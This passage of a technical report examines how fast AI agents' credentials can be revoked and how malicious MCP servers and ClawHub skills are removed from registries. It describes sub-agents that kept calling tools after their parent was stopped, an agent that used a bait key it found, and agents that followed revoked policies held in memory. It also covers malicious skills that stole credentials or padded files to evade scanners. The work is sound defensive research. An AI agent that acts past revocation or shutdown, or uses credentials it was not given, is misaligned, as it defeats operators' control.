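*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) reports a measured delay. In its design, the agent has no credentials for the cloud systems it works on. It submits each planned change for approval and receives a certificate for that change alone. A program called the broker checks the certificate, obtains a short-lived credential and makes the change.

Revocation works through a single counter. Each certificate records the counter's value at the time of approval, and the broker rejects any certificate with a lower value than the current one. Raising the counter therefore cancels every outstanding certificate, including those of honest agents, which then need new approvals. The measured delay is the time taken to stop all agents, not to remove one bad agent.

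The broker fetched the counter every five seconds and kept the value for at most five seconds. After someone raised the counter, the broker took 2.6 seconds on average, and 5.2 seconds at most, to refuse all requests that relied on old certificates. A change made at a random moment should wait 2.5 seconds on average, and five at most, for the next poll, which leaves 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for the network and processing. With polling once a minute, the delay would presumably be about 30 seconds on average and about a minute at most.

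The same tests suggest that a much shorter delay would have added little overhead. Reading the stored counter took 0.03 milliseconds, and querying the revocation service took 2.4. The broker's total overhead was 28 milliseconds for a change to Kubernetes, which manages software containers, and 137 for a change to Amazon's cloud. A live check before every change would have added between 2% and 9% to that overhead and removed most of the delay. It would also have sent a central service one query per change, and He and Yu are already concerned about the load when thousands of brokers poll every five seconds.

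He and Yu simulated an outage in which the broker could not reach the revocation service. The stored counter value expired after five seconds, and the broker then refused every request until the connection returned. An attacker who blocks the service can therefore hide a revocation for only about five seconds, but can also stop all the agents' changes. He and Yu give human operators a separate route with its own credentials for such emergencies.

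The gateways in the Keycloak experiment had no such safeguard and kept accepting an agent unless they received notice that it had been revoked. If each gateway had required a new confirmation through receiver B every five seconds, the broken link would have stopped the revoked agent almost at once, but it would also have stopped every legitimate agent behind the same receiver.

The 5.2-second figure covers only new requests to the broker. Credentials the broker has already obtained last 60 seconds for Kubernetes and 900 seconds for Amazon's cloud, the shortest lifetime Amazon allows. Raising the counter does not cancel these credentials, so someone who copied an Amazon credential just before the cut-off could use it for up to 15 minutes. In He and Yu's design, each credential works only for particular actions and resources, which limits what a copy can do.

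### Heartbeats and bait

Deochake tested a system in which sub-agents need heartbeats from their parent to log in, using agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini. Five sub-agents kept calling tools after the operator stopped their parent. With ordinary one-hour access tokens, they made 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds before the measurement ended, and the tokens were valid for another 59 minutes. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that.

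The workers made about four calls a second in both cases, so heartbeats reduced the number of calls only by shortening the time. In a larger test with 49 agents on four levels, stopping the top agent cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds, under the limit of 20. In another test, a sub-agent two levels down lost access after 8.16 seconds, slightly over the limit of 8, but Deochake counts that test as passed.

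*Optional Traps* measured the shortest delay, at most 303 milliseconds, including the time to detect the attacker. An attacking agent logged in to a decoy server, which raised an alert, and a gateway then refused the agent's valid token. The delay was measured from the start of the login to the first refusal. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests afterwards. This was a single observation on one machine, and the same gateway recorded and enforced the revocation, so no notice had to travel to other relying parties.

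Revoking agents this quickly depends on skipping human review, so a legitimate agent can be revoked by mistake. In another run, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used a fake key that it found on the server, and the gateway blocked it. The gateway's blocks are in effect 15-minute suspensions, so the mistake did much less harm than a permanent revocation would have.

| Experiment | The clock starts when | The clock stops when | Time |
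|---|---|---|---|
| He and Yu | The revocation counter goes up | The broker refuses all old certificates | 2.6 s on average, 5.2 s at most |
| Deochake, five workers | The operator stops the parent agent | The last worker's call succeeds | 11.9 s |
| *Optional Traps*, decoy login | The attacker starts to log in to the decoy | The gateway first refuses the attacker | At most 0.3 s |

Revocation times can't be compared without knowing when each measurement ends. A benchmark in *NostrAgent* (2026), a decentralised identity design, measures the time until all three relays that distribute identity records serve the revoked status. This includes publication but not the time relying parties need to fetch the status and act on it.

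### What carries over to a public registry

None of these experiments involved a public discovery registry. The main obstacle to applying the C0–C5 check there is determining the set $G(e)$. Liu and colleagues fix the list of gateways before each test, so their verdict covers only those gateways. A company can list its own gateways, but a registry has no complete list of the parties that have looked up an agent, kept a copy of its address or received a call from it. The registry can confirm C0, and perhaps C2 and C3 for relying parties that subscribe to its notices. The half-second target for the ANS log applies to C0. Evidence for C5 would have to come from the order books and payment records of parties unknown to the registry.

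Collecting receipts from very many parties would also be slow. The prototype monitor took 3.8 seconds to save receipts from 1,024 gateways one at a time, and at that rate a million would take about an hour. Saving them in batches should fix the delay, but it wouldn't help with relying parties that never send a receipt.

The broker's rule of refusing when its information is too old carries over better, because nobody has to know who is applying it. If every relying party refuses agents whose status information is more than five minutes old, a revoked agent loses access everywhere within five minutes, even at parties unknown to the registry. The registry can't verify that they all follow the rule, but it could test a sample by revoking a dummy agent's credential and letting the agent keep calling relying parties that have agreed to take part.

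Average delays are a poor guide with many relying parties, since cut-off time depends on the slowest. If $n$ parties poll every five seconds at independent moments, the expected wait until the last one learns of a revocation is

$$\frac{5n}{n+1} \text{ seconds},$$

which is 2.5 seconds for one party, 3.75 for three and 4.95 for a hundred. He and Yu ran three copies of their broker, yet their average of 2.6 seconds is what a single copy would give, so the copies may have polled together or the measurement may have covered only one. A public registry should plan for the whole polling interval.

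It can also be unclear which agents a revocation should reach. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, consider an agent that has received authority from two others, only one of which withdraws it. Under their rule, an agent should lose its authority only if every chain of delegation leading to it runs through the withdrawn link. They replayed 500 recorded runs of agent workflows and found that revoking everything below a withdrawn link would have wrongly cut off a shared agent in 320 cases. Revoking only within one organisation misses agents elsewhere whose only authority came through that link. Checking the rule requires a signed list of all the agents involved, which public registries also lack.

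A relying party that is an AI agent may also act on what it remembers. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five systems that store an agent's long-term memory, using company policies that a newer policy had replaced. None of the systems enforced the revocation in every case. Two returned both policies and ranked the revoked one first, and agents using these two took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The tests did not involve credentials, but a purchasing agent that has stored "this supplier's agent is approved" could make the same mistake after receiving the revocation. Having its software check the supplier's status before each deal, outside the model's memory, would be safer.

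## What the record of web certificates shows

Browsers and websites have used expiry dates, revocation lists and status endpoints for decades, between parties that don't know each other and while under attack. Their record therefore covers conditions that short experiments on a few machines cannot reproduce. Part of that record applies directly to agents, because the server certificates in ANS come from the same public certificate authorities that issue certificates to ordinary websites.

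### What website operators did after Heartbleed

On 7 April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption software on many web servers. An attacker could send a server a one-byte test message, claim that it was much longer, and receive up to 64 kilobytes of whatever was next to it in memory. That memory could include the server's private key, and OpenSSL kept no record of the request. Every operator of a vulnerable server therefore had to patch the software, get a new certificate for a new key, and revoke the old certificate.

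In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014), Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues measured how many operators reissued and revoked their certificates. They took 28 scans of the internet from October 2013 to April 2014 and kept 628,692 valid certificates for the million most popular domains. They used the protocol features that servers offered to infer which servers had ever run software with the Heartbleed flaw, including those since patched. This left 107,712 certificates whose keys an attacker could have read.

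| Job | Share done about three weeks after the announcement |
|---|---|
| Patch the server | About 90% |
| Replace the certificate | 27% |
| Revoke the old certificate | Under 13% |

The share of exposed certificates not yet revoked after $x$ days closely followed the curve

$$0.179\,e^{-0.073x} + 0.830.$$

The curve for the share of exposed certificates not yet revoked levels off at 83%, and the gap above that level halves every 9.5 days. If the trend continued, operators would never revoke about five in six of them. Three weeks of data can't establish that, but a later study found that operators soon went back to their old habits.

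People caused most of the delay. Of the revocation lists that Zhang and colleagues downloaded, 95% were less than a day old, so certificate authorities could have published revocations quickly. Revocations dropped on each of the three weekends after the Heartbleed announcement. Of the certificates that operators replaced because of Heartbleed, 60% stayed unrevoked, so a thief with the old key could still have used the old certificate. In 4% of these replacements, the new certificate used the same key as the old one, so replacing it gave no protection against a stolen key.

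The study counts keys that someone could have stolen, and nobody knows how many were stolen. Some operators may have judged the risk to be small, but they had no way to check. A fifth of the certificates that they replaced but did not revoke had at least two years left before they expired.

### What browsers did with revoked certificates

Revoking a certificate only helps if browsers then refuse it. Liu, Tome and colleagues tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (2015). They set the browsers to trust their own test certificate authority and created 244 test cases, some with a revoked certificate and some with a revocation status server that was down. A script then tried to load a file from each test site, and if the file loaded, the browser had accepted the certificate.

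No browser passed every test with its default settings. Chrome on a Mac checked revocation status only for "extended validation" certificates, which authorities issue after a closer look at the owner's identity. Firefox used OCSP but ignored revocation lists. No mobile browser checked revocation status. Chrome on Android requested a stapled status but accepted the certificate even when the staple marked it as revoked. If the status of a site's own certificate was unavailable, Internet Explorer 11 refused the site and version 10 asked the user, while most other browsers connected without a warning.

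Website operators did little to help with revocation checking. Only about 3% of certificates were used exclusively on servers that supported stapling, although every major web server program could do it.

### Why browsers came to fail open

Browser makers had commercial reasons to accept certificates they couldn't check. If an authority's status server is down and one browser refuses a page that a rival loads, users blame the browser that refused it. Checks also slow page loading. Mozilla's *CRLite*, a 2025 article on Firefox's replacement for OCSP, reports a median delay of 100 milliseconds per OCSP request, and a page may load content from dozens of domains. Revocation lists were slower still because of their size. In the 2015 data, the median certificate pointed to a list of 51 kilobytes, and the largest list was 76 megabytes.

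A live check gives little protection if the browser fails open. To use a website's stolen key, a thief has to get between the visitor and the site, for instance on a shared wireless network. A thief in that position can usually block the status request too, as Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* pointed out after Heartbleed, so the browser accepts the certificate. *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (APNIC, 2026) quotes posts by Adam Langley, a Google engineer, who called online checking useless "because it doesn't stop attacks."

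Liu, Tome and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion: browsers should fail closed, refusing a connection when they cannot check the certificate's status. This would warn users and put pressure on authorities with unreliable servers, and content delivery networks could keep the status answers available. They also described a deadlock in which operators saw no point in revoking certificates because browsers rarely checked, while browser makers saw no point in checking because operators rarely revoked. No browser maker wanted to be the first to fail closed, since that would turn visitors away.

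### Lists that the browser already holds

Google instead collected revocations itself and sent them to Chrome in advance, in files called CRLSets. Chrome could then look up a certificate on the user's own computer, with no request for an attacker to block. But Google capped the file at 250 kilobytes, and Liu, Tome and colleagues found only 0.35% of all revocations in it. Even for the thousand most popular domains, it contained just 41 of 392 revoked certificates. Of the revocations that were included, 60% were added within a day and over 90% within two, not counting the time Chrome needed to fetch the file.

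Google meant the list to cover the most important revocations, and selected them partly by the reason the authority had recorded. But authorities record reasons badly. Only about 1% of the revocations that Zhang and colleagues attributed to Heartbleed were recorded as "key compromise", although all of them were made because a key might have been compromised. Mozilla argues that a browser therefore has to check every revocation.

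Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues, in *CRLite* (2017), had proposed a way to fit them all into a small file. Mozilla built the system but found the downloads too large to switch it on for everyone. Schanck (2025), in *Clubcards for the WebPKI*, shrank them with a new data structure. With rounded figures from November 2024, it works like this:

1. Mozilla gathers the known certificates from public transparency logs and marks the revoked ones using the authorities' lists. This gives about 900 million valid certificates and 8 million revoked ones.
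2. A first filter recognises every revoked certificate but also wrongly matches one valid certificate in 64, or about 14 million. It needs six bits per revoked certificate, 48 million bits in all.
3. Because Mozilla knows all the certificates, it can find those 14 million errors in advance. A second table stores one bit for each of the 22 million matches to tell the revoked certificates from the valid ones.

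For $r$ revoked certificates out of $n$, and an error rate of $2^{-k}$ in the first filter, the total is roughly

$$rk + r + \frac{n-r}{2^k} \text{ bits},$$

or 70 million bits here, which is 8.8 megabytes. Schanck's "clubcard" then treats each issuer separately. Some issuers revoke a far larger share of their certificates than others, and a filter that takes account of this needs less space. The result was 6.7 megabytes.

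| System | Share of revocations | Download | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's CRLSets, 2025 | About 1% | 600 kB daily | 600 kB |
| CRLite before clubcards, mid-2024 | All in the logs | 18 MB every 10 days, plus 800 kB a day | 2.6 MB |
| CRLite with clubcards, test version of Firefox | All in the logs | 6.7 MB every 22 days, plus 27 kB every 6 hours | About 410 kB |
| CRLite in desktop Firefox, 2025 | All in the logs | 4 MB every 45 days, plus updates every 12 hours | 300 kB |

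Mozilla turned CRLite on for all desktop users in Firefox 137 and planned to drop OCSP for ordinary certificates in Firefox 142. The median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56 to 40 milliseconds as CRLite took over 80% of the checks. Schanck found that the filters had information on 93% of the certificates that users of the test version encountered. A revocation can take more than 12 hours to reach a user, because the authority has to publish it and Mozilla has to build the update before Firefox fetches it. That is slow for a stolen key, but much better than in browsers that never checked.

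### The end of OCSP and the move to short lifetimes

Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason and cost as another. At its peak that year the service handled about 340 billion requests a month. Google Trust Services put off the end of its own OCSP support until 1 May 2026 because some customers still depended on it (*October 2025*, 2025).

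Software without a browser's built-in lists now has to download revocation lists from these authorities. APNIC shows one that Let's Encrypt signed on 22 April 2026, with 1,562 revoked certificates and the next update due on 1 May. A client that kept the list until then could have accepted a revoked certificate for nine days. OCSP hadn't been much faster, since a Let's Encrypt response in 2022 was valid for a week.

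Langley suggested about 15 years ago that authorities issue certificates for only a few days and forget about revocation. Let's Encrypt announced on 15 January 2026 that it now offers certificates that last 160 hours. The announcement, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026), calls revocation unreliable and says the short lifetime makes it less necessary. A 160-hour certificate expires well before that nine-day list, so a client that keeps the list for its full term gains nothing from it. The short certificates are optional, and *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, also from Let's Encrypt, reports that the vast majority of its certificates still lasted 90 days in July 2026.

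Everyone else is also shortening certificate lifetimes, but more slowly. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to cut the maximum lifetime of web certificates in stages. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 certificate authorities and all four voting browser makers in favour, none against and five authorities abstaining. Scott Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* lists the dates. The last column below assumes that a certificate has the maximum lifetime and that its key leaks at a random moment during it.

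| Issued from | Maximum lifetime | Average time left after a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days |

Let's Encrypt will shorten certificate lifetimes a little faster. Its default lifetime will fall to 64 days on 10 February 2027 and to 45 days on 16 February 2028, according to heise online's *Web PKI*.

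APNIC doubts that shorter certificate lifetimes make the web much safer, because attackers now need only minutes or hours, so 45 days is hardly better than 90. That seems right for quick thefts. The forum's case rests more on slower problems, such as a domain changing hands while the old owner's certificate is still valid, and on clients enforcing expiry dates very reliably but status checks badly.

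Even with short lifetimes, expiry shuts out someone who has stolen a key only if the operator changes the key at renewal or somebody stops the renewals. Certificates are public, so the thief can use any new certificate issued for the same key. Langley's proposal explicitly let servers keep their keys, and Zhang and colleagues found that up to 53% of replacement certificates reused the old key.

### How authorities have met revocation deadlines

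The forum's rules give an authority 24 hours to revoke a certificate in the most serious cases, such as a leaked key, and five days for most other faults. An authority can easily meet these deadlines for a single certificate, but it struggles when one of its mistakes affects millions, because every site that hasn't installed a replacement in time will break for visitors whose browsers check for revocation.

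In early 2020 Let's Encrypt found that its software had skipped some checks of CAA records, in which domain owners list the authorities that may issue certificates for them. It announced that it would revoke more than three million certificates under the five-day rule. It revoked 1.7 million but let the deadline pass for at least 1.3 million, because revoking those would have broken sites that had not yet replaced them and hurt too many honest users. The decision is easy to defend, since most of the remaining certificates were probably harmless and all of them would expire within 90 days. In July 2024 a customer of another authority, DigiCert, obtained a court order to stop a revocation due within 24 hours.

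The CA/Browser Forum writes in its own ballot that revocation "does not consistently occur as expected," even for clearly identified certificates with a fixed deadline. A 24-hour rule requires every site to be able to replace its certificate within a day, and the forum concedes that many operators have never worked that way. It expects shorter lifetimes to help with this also, because an operator who has to renew every few weeks will probably automate renewal and can then replace a certificate at short notice.

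Revoking many certificates at once can also be expensive. Schanck cites an estimate by Cloudflare, a large web hosting and security company, that the revocations after Heartbleed added $400,000 to one authority's monthly bandwidth bill.

### What carries over to agents

People will very likely be slow to revoke agent certificates too. In ANS, as on the web, a stolen key stays valid until someone asks to revoke it, and getting a new certificate doesn't revoke the old one. In 2014, some sites replaced their certificates but left the old ones unrevoked. A registry could avoid this by automatically revoking the old credential when an operator reports a leak and registers a new key.

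*Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) explains that website owners on hosting platforms generally have no direct control over revocation, because the platform holds the private key and requests the certificates. A company whose agent runs on someone else's platform could be in the same position, and should find out before an incident who can request revocation.

Agent developers have the same reasons to fail open that browser makers had. A framework that refuses a supplier's agent during an outage will look broken next to one that connects. Agents also start from a weaker position, because most of the progress since 2015 has been in browsers. Aas (2024), in *Intent to End OCSP Service*, expected no effect on websites and their visitors but warned that some non-browser software might be affected. A post on the blog Insufficient Coffee (2020) said that for many such tools, checking revocation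 doesn't matter much, because revocations are rare and the consequences small. An agent that makes payments is also non-browser software, and its developers may well inherit a default of not checking revocation from the libraries they use.

Langley's argument against live checks is weaker for agents. A thief with an agent's identity key can call a relying party from anywhere, without intercepting a connection, and usually can't block the relying party's request to the issuer without taking down the status server. A live check would therefore catch the thief most of the time, even if the relying party fails open. The delay also matters less, since 100 milliseconds is a lot for a web page but adds little to an agent step that takes several seconds. So the fact that browsers dropped live checks isn't enough reason for agent designers to drop them too.

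The size problem that held up CRLite for years hardly arises for agent registries. For a million agents with 1% revoked, the theoretical minimum size of a complete revocation list is about 10 kilobytes, and an ordinary compressed status list is not much larger. Web certificates needed cleverer methods because there are hundreds of millions of them and they have no fixed position in a shared list.

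No company can deliver the list to all agents, because they run on many frameworks from many developers. By contrast, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, which cast all the browser votes on the 47-day schedule, can between them change how most people's browsers treat a certificate. After attackers broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar in 2011, browser makers removed it with software updates.

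*Atlas* (2026), a scheme for connected devices from different manufacturers, offers a partial substitute. Its central service regularly publishes a compressed filter of revoked certificates for each manufacturer. Gateways subscribe to the filters and check devices as they connect, without contacting the certificate authority. An agent registry could publish such a filter, and companies could apply it at the gateways their agents' traffic passes through, whatever framework each agent uses. But every company would have to subscribe, whereas Firefox users got CRLite without doing anything. Like a status list, the filter would need an end date.

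## Removing entries from live registries of agents and tools

Maintainers of a registry of tools for AI agents can usually change only their own record of a tool. The change then has to pass through other catalogues before it reaches users, some of whom installed the tool weeks earlier. Browser makers had more direct control after attackers broke into DigiNotar, because they could change the software on most people's computers.

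### What the MCP Registry removes and keeps

The official MCP Registry holds descriptions of servers but not their code. In *The MCP Registry*, Lebedel (2026) counted just over 23,700 servers in the registry on 20 August 2026. Each description points to a package on a site such as npm, which hosts JavaScript software, or to the web address of a server that the publisher runs. The package or server stays in place when the registry's maintainers remove the description. Anyone who finds a malicious server should therefore report it both to the site that hosts the package and on the registry's GitHub page, according to Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

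According to the Model Context Protocol registry's moderation policy, the registry's maintainers remove illegal content (including hacking tools and copyright violations), malware regardless of its author's intent, spam, and servers that don't work. They leave up servers that are buggy, duplicate another server, offer adult content or have security vulnerabilities. They want to keep the registry open and let other catalogues apply stricter rules, and they tell users of the data to "assume minimal-to-no moderation."

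A registry can reasonably keep listing servers that have security flaws. Most software has flaws at some point, publishers can often fix them within days, and removing a server would disrupt everyone who depends on it. But an attacker who exploits a flaw in a legitimate server can do as much harm as someone who publishes a malicious one. An "active" status therefore doesn't show that a server is safe to use, and a company that wants to block vulnerable servers needs another source of warnings.

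A removed server's description normally stays readable under the status "deleted". Model Context Protocol's *Admin Operations* calls this a soft delete. Administrators overwrite the content only in rare cases, usually because the law requires it. A company that finds an unfamiliar server on its machines can use the record to help identify it.

### Whether a publisher can undo a deletion

On 28 February 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) changed its registry's code to let anyone with permission to publish a server mark it as "active", "deprecated" or "deleted", and switch between these in any direction. The publisher can add a message of up to 500 characters, such as a recommendation to use a newer version. In May, the project's FAQ page still included the statement that publishers couldn't delete a server, but Lebedel's August guide gives the command for doing so.

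An honest publisher can therefore undo a mistake, but the description of the change makes no exception for servers that the maintainers deleted. If the software follows this description literally, a publisher could set a server back to "active" after the maintainers removed it as malware, unless the maintainers had also withdrawn the publisher's permission to publish. A separate status that only moderators can lift would prevent this.

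It would also make the reason for a deletion clearer. *MCP Registry Aggregators*, the Model Context Protocol's guide for catalogues that copy the registry, says that "deleted" typically indicates that a server broke the moderation policy. Since February, it can also mean that a company retired an old product. A catalogue operator who wanted to alert everyone who had installed malware would have to guess which reason applied, unless someone had filled in the message.

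### How copied catalogues add delay

Most users see the MCP Registry's data only through marketplaces and other catalogues, which copy it and add ratings or security scans. In the 2025 discussion *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*, a member of the team that runs two Microsoft software catalogues, NuGet.org and the VS Marketplace, raised the problem this creates for removing malicious entries. Catalogues that copy the registry have to keep checking it to find out whether any entries have been removed.

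The project expects these catalogues to fetch data about once an hour, and its guide adds that they "may prefer" to drop deleted servers. Model Context Protocol also expects companies with strict security requirements to run private catalogues of their own. A deletion could then pass through three layers, each with its own polling interval. Suppose the maintainers delete a malicious server at 10:00 on a Monday, and every layer happens to have fetched its data just too early:

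| Layer | Fetches new data | Last fetch before the change was available | Learns of the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public marketplace | Every hour | Monday 9:59 | Monday 10:59 |
| Company catalogue | Every 4 hours | Monday 10:58 | Monday 14:58 |
| Developer's client program | Every 24 hours | Monday 14:57 | Tuesday 14:57 |

The client program goes on offering the server for almost 29 hours. With polling intervals $I_1, I_2, \dots, I_m$, and ignoring the time each transfer takes,

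$$T_{\max} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} I_j, \qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{m} I_j,$$

where the average assumes that the layers poll at independent, random moments. Here it is 14.5 hours. If the marketplace polled every five minutes instead of every hour, the worst case would fall only to 28 hours and 5 minutes. If the client program polled hourly, it would fall to 6 hours.

All of this depends on every layer acting on the deletion, which a catalogue can easily miss. The February change hides deleted servers from the registry's ordinary list but includes them when a catalogue requests only the changes since a given time. A catalogue that downloads the whole list each time therefore gets no notice of a deletion and has to detect the missing entry itself. If its software only adds and updates entries, the malicious server stays listed indefinitely. ANS suppression events have a similar weakness,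 since independent discovery services can ignore them.

The maintainers considered notifying catalogues directly through news feeds or webhooks, which are messages that the registry would send to each subscriber (Model Context Protocol, 2025, meeting notes for 2 October). A simpler short-term option was a filter for recent changes, which the registry now has. They also discussed what to do if a server's name were itself illegal, since a deletion notice would have to repeat it. One suggestion, described in the notes as hacky, was to email everyone on the project's contact list.

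### The postmark-mcp package

Deleting an entry from every catalogue, even instantly, leaves installed copies running, as users of postmark-mcp found in September 2025. The package let an AI assistant send email through Postmark, a commercial email service, and took its name from Postmark's official project. According to The Hacker News (2025), a developer uploaded it to npm on 15 September and two days later released version 1.0.16, which added one line that blind-copied every email to the developer.

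The security company Koi noticed the change with an automatic scanner and asked the developer about it. The developer did not reply but deleted the package from npm. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, Koi published its findings on 25 September. This was eight days after the bad version appeared. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of flawed and malicious packages, was published early the next morning and identified 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

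The deletion protected people who had not yet installed the package, but copies already on users' machines kept forwarding email. Koi advised users to uninstall the package and change any passwords they had sent by email. Nobody knows how many copies were running. The Hacker News gives 1,643 downloads in total. Koi guessed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, by 300 organisations, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Those guesses would mean 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day.

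Two other measures could have worked better than removal from a catalogue. All the copied emails went to one address at one domain, so shutting down that domain's email would have stopped the leak from every installation. A company that waited ten days before installing any new version would have avoided 1.0.16, because Koi found it with a scanner and did not need a victim to complain. The same rule would also delay urgent security fixes.

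Koi describes a tool that had won its users' trust over fifteen clean versions. According to dates reported by The Hacker News, those versions appeared within about two days, so they would have been weak evidence for a registry that gave new versions more freedom after a clean record.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

The largest documented removals come from ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that became popular in early 2026. ClawHub lists skills, which are mostly written instructions for doing a task. A malicious skill can use whatever access the agent has to files, passwords and the command line.

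OpenSourceMalware dates the first wave of malicious skills to 27–29 January 2026. Koi made the campaign public on 1 February. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February another security team had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The skills installed programs that stole passwords saved in browsers, cryptocurrency wallet data, and the keys to AI services and remote computers.

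Removing a malicious entry may achieve little if the attacker can publish another. On 2 February the security company Snyk found a skill called "clawhub" that posed as an official tool and already had 7,743 downloads. ClawHub removed it on 3 February. Later that day, according to Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*, another researcher found that the attacker had returned with "clawdhub1". The new skill had nearly 100 installations and was still available when Snyk published its warning on 4 February.

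ClawHub then began to screen skills with VirusTotal, which combines the results of many virus scanners, and with its own scanner, ClawScan. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five harmful skills there between February and May. One of them, "omnicogg", had 22 megabytes of padding in a text file, and many scanners skip files that large. Another company had publicly described this skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May. After Unit 42 reported all five, ClawHub's operators deleted them and banned the accounts.

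| Entry | Published | Found or disclosed | Removed | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp 1.0.16 | 17 September 2025 | By 25 September | By the developer, after Koi's enquiry | Installed copies still forwarding email |
| "clawhub" skill | By 2 February 2026 | 2 February | 3 February | Up to 7,743 downloaded copies, and a renamed version the same day |
| "omnicogg" skill | By March 2026 | March | After Unit 42's report, mid-May or later | Any copies downloaded in the two months or so after disclosure |
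| Two TradingView skills | 17 May 2026 | By Unit 42, in May | After Unit 42's report | Any installed copies |

Uninstalling a skill may not be enough either. Unit 42 describes how some skills in the early campaigns scheduled jobs on the user's computer, and those jobs kept contacting the attacker's server after the skill was gone. Another of the five, "money-radar", fetched a list of financial products from its publisher's server each time it ran and steered users to links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations on every installed copy, whether or not ClawHub still listed the skill.

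### How long malicious skills stay listed

*From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) provides the best available evidence on how many malicious skills ClawHub eventually removes. The researchers took a snapshot of 66,157 skills on 20 April 2026, ran their own scanner on it and tested what the suspicious skills did. After reviewing the results by hand, they confirmed that 627 skills were malicious. On 15 July, 86 days later, they could identify only 23 of them in the registry.

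By July, 96% of the 627 malicious skills had been removed from ClawHub, but most of those came from two publishers. The two had published 552 of the skills, all of which were gone. Of the other 75, 23 (31%) were still listed. ClawHub was evidently good at clearing out accounts that had published hundreds of malicious skills, and much slower with the rest.

Two dates aren't enough to determine how long any single skill was listed, but the snapshot suggests that some stayed up for months. It includes 20 malicious skills from the publisher that Snyk had named 11 weeks earlier, in early February. Some of these may have been visible but blocked from download, since Unit 42 reports that ClawHub removed the early skills or marked them as malicious.

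Detection seems to take longer than removal. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) identified 157 malicious skills among 98,380, and all 157 were removed after the researchers reported them. But ClawHub's own scanners often miss problems or disagree. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) compared three scanners' results for 61,990 skills and found disagreement on 23,702 (38%). They also had two people review a sample of 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. After weighting the results to represent the 276 skills they had sampled from, they found that the three scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the cases the reviewers thought deserved a closer look. That standard is broader than malice, so the scanners may do better on outright malware.

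Letting scanners delist skills automatically would save time but would also remove skills from honest publishers. On a test set that was half malicious, the scanner in *From Instructions to Exploits* was right about 80% of the time when it flagged a skill. In the full registry, where about 1% of skills were confirmed as malicious, it flagged 2,473 skills, of which only 627, or about one in four, were confirmed. Hiding a flagged skill until someone has reviewed it, and restoring it quickly if it is harmless, seems better than deleting it automatically.

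### Disabling an agent in a company directory

A company that manages its own agents has more control than a public registry, because it can also stop them from logging in. Microsoft Entra, a service that manages accounts and logins for companies, gives agents their own identities. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes how an administrator opens the list of agents, selects one and clicks "Disable". The agent can no longer log in or obtain new access tokens, but its record stays in the directory for investigators. The administrator can also disable a blueprint, the parent object for a group of agents, or set a policy that blocks every agent identity in the company.

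Microsoft gives no figure for how fast the block takes effect. Since it applies to new tokens, an agent may be able to keep using a token it already has until that token expires. The company-wide policy could take longer, because Microsoft recommends first running it in a mode that only reports what it would have blocked. Administrators who do this well before an incident can have the policy ready to switch on.

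Microsoft Entra checks for six types of unusual behaviour by agents, such as a sudden rise in logins. Microsoft describes these detections as offline, so they presumably come after the behaviour. An administrator then reviews the report and can confirm that the agent is compromised, dismiss the warning or disable the agent.

In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's service for building agents, an administrator can quarantine the agent itself and lift the quarantine later. According to Microsoft, users who try to talk to a quarantined agent get an error message, and its makers can edit it but not test it. This is close to the pause needed for a hijacked agent, which GoDaddy's revocation interface doesn't offer.

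Neither measure covers everything. Agents built with older versions of Microsoft's tools may have ordinary application accounts, which a policy for agent identities would miss. Microsoft also warns that blocking agent identities may push teams to use such accounts instead, making their agents harder to tell apart from other software. The tools for tracking agents are changing too, since Microsoft began retiring Entra's agent registry pages on 1 May 2026 in favour of a product called Agent 365, as it announced in *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365* (2026).

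### Returning under a new name

A banned publisher on a public registry can usually open another account. "clawdhub1" returned less than two days after the original was discovered. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports the same pattern more widely, finding that attackers publish identical malicious skills under new names or authors, often many at a time.

In early 2026, ClawHub required publishers to have an account at least one week old, which did little to stop the campaign with 1,184 skills. An attacker who opens one account a day will, after the first week, have a newly eligible account every day. Honest newcomers also have to wait a week, but that is a short delay for someone who plans to maintain a skill for years.

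Limiting uploads per user would slow such a campaign more. By default, the MCP Registry allows each user ten publications a day. At that rate, the account with 677 skills would have needed 68 days to publish them, and the twelve accounts together would have needed about ten days to publish all 1,184. Few honest newcomers publish more than ten servers a day, and administrators can exempt those who do. An attacker can still publish more by using more accounts.

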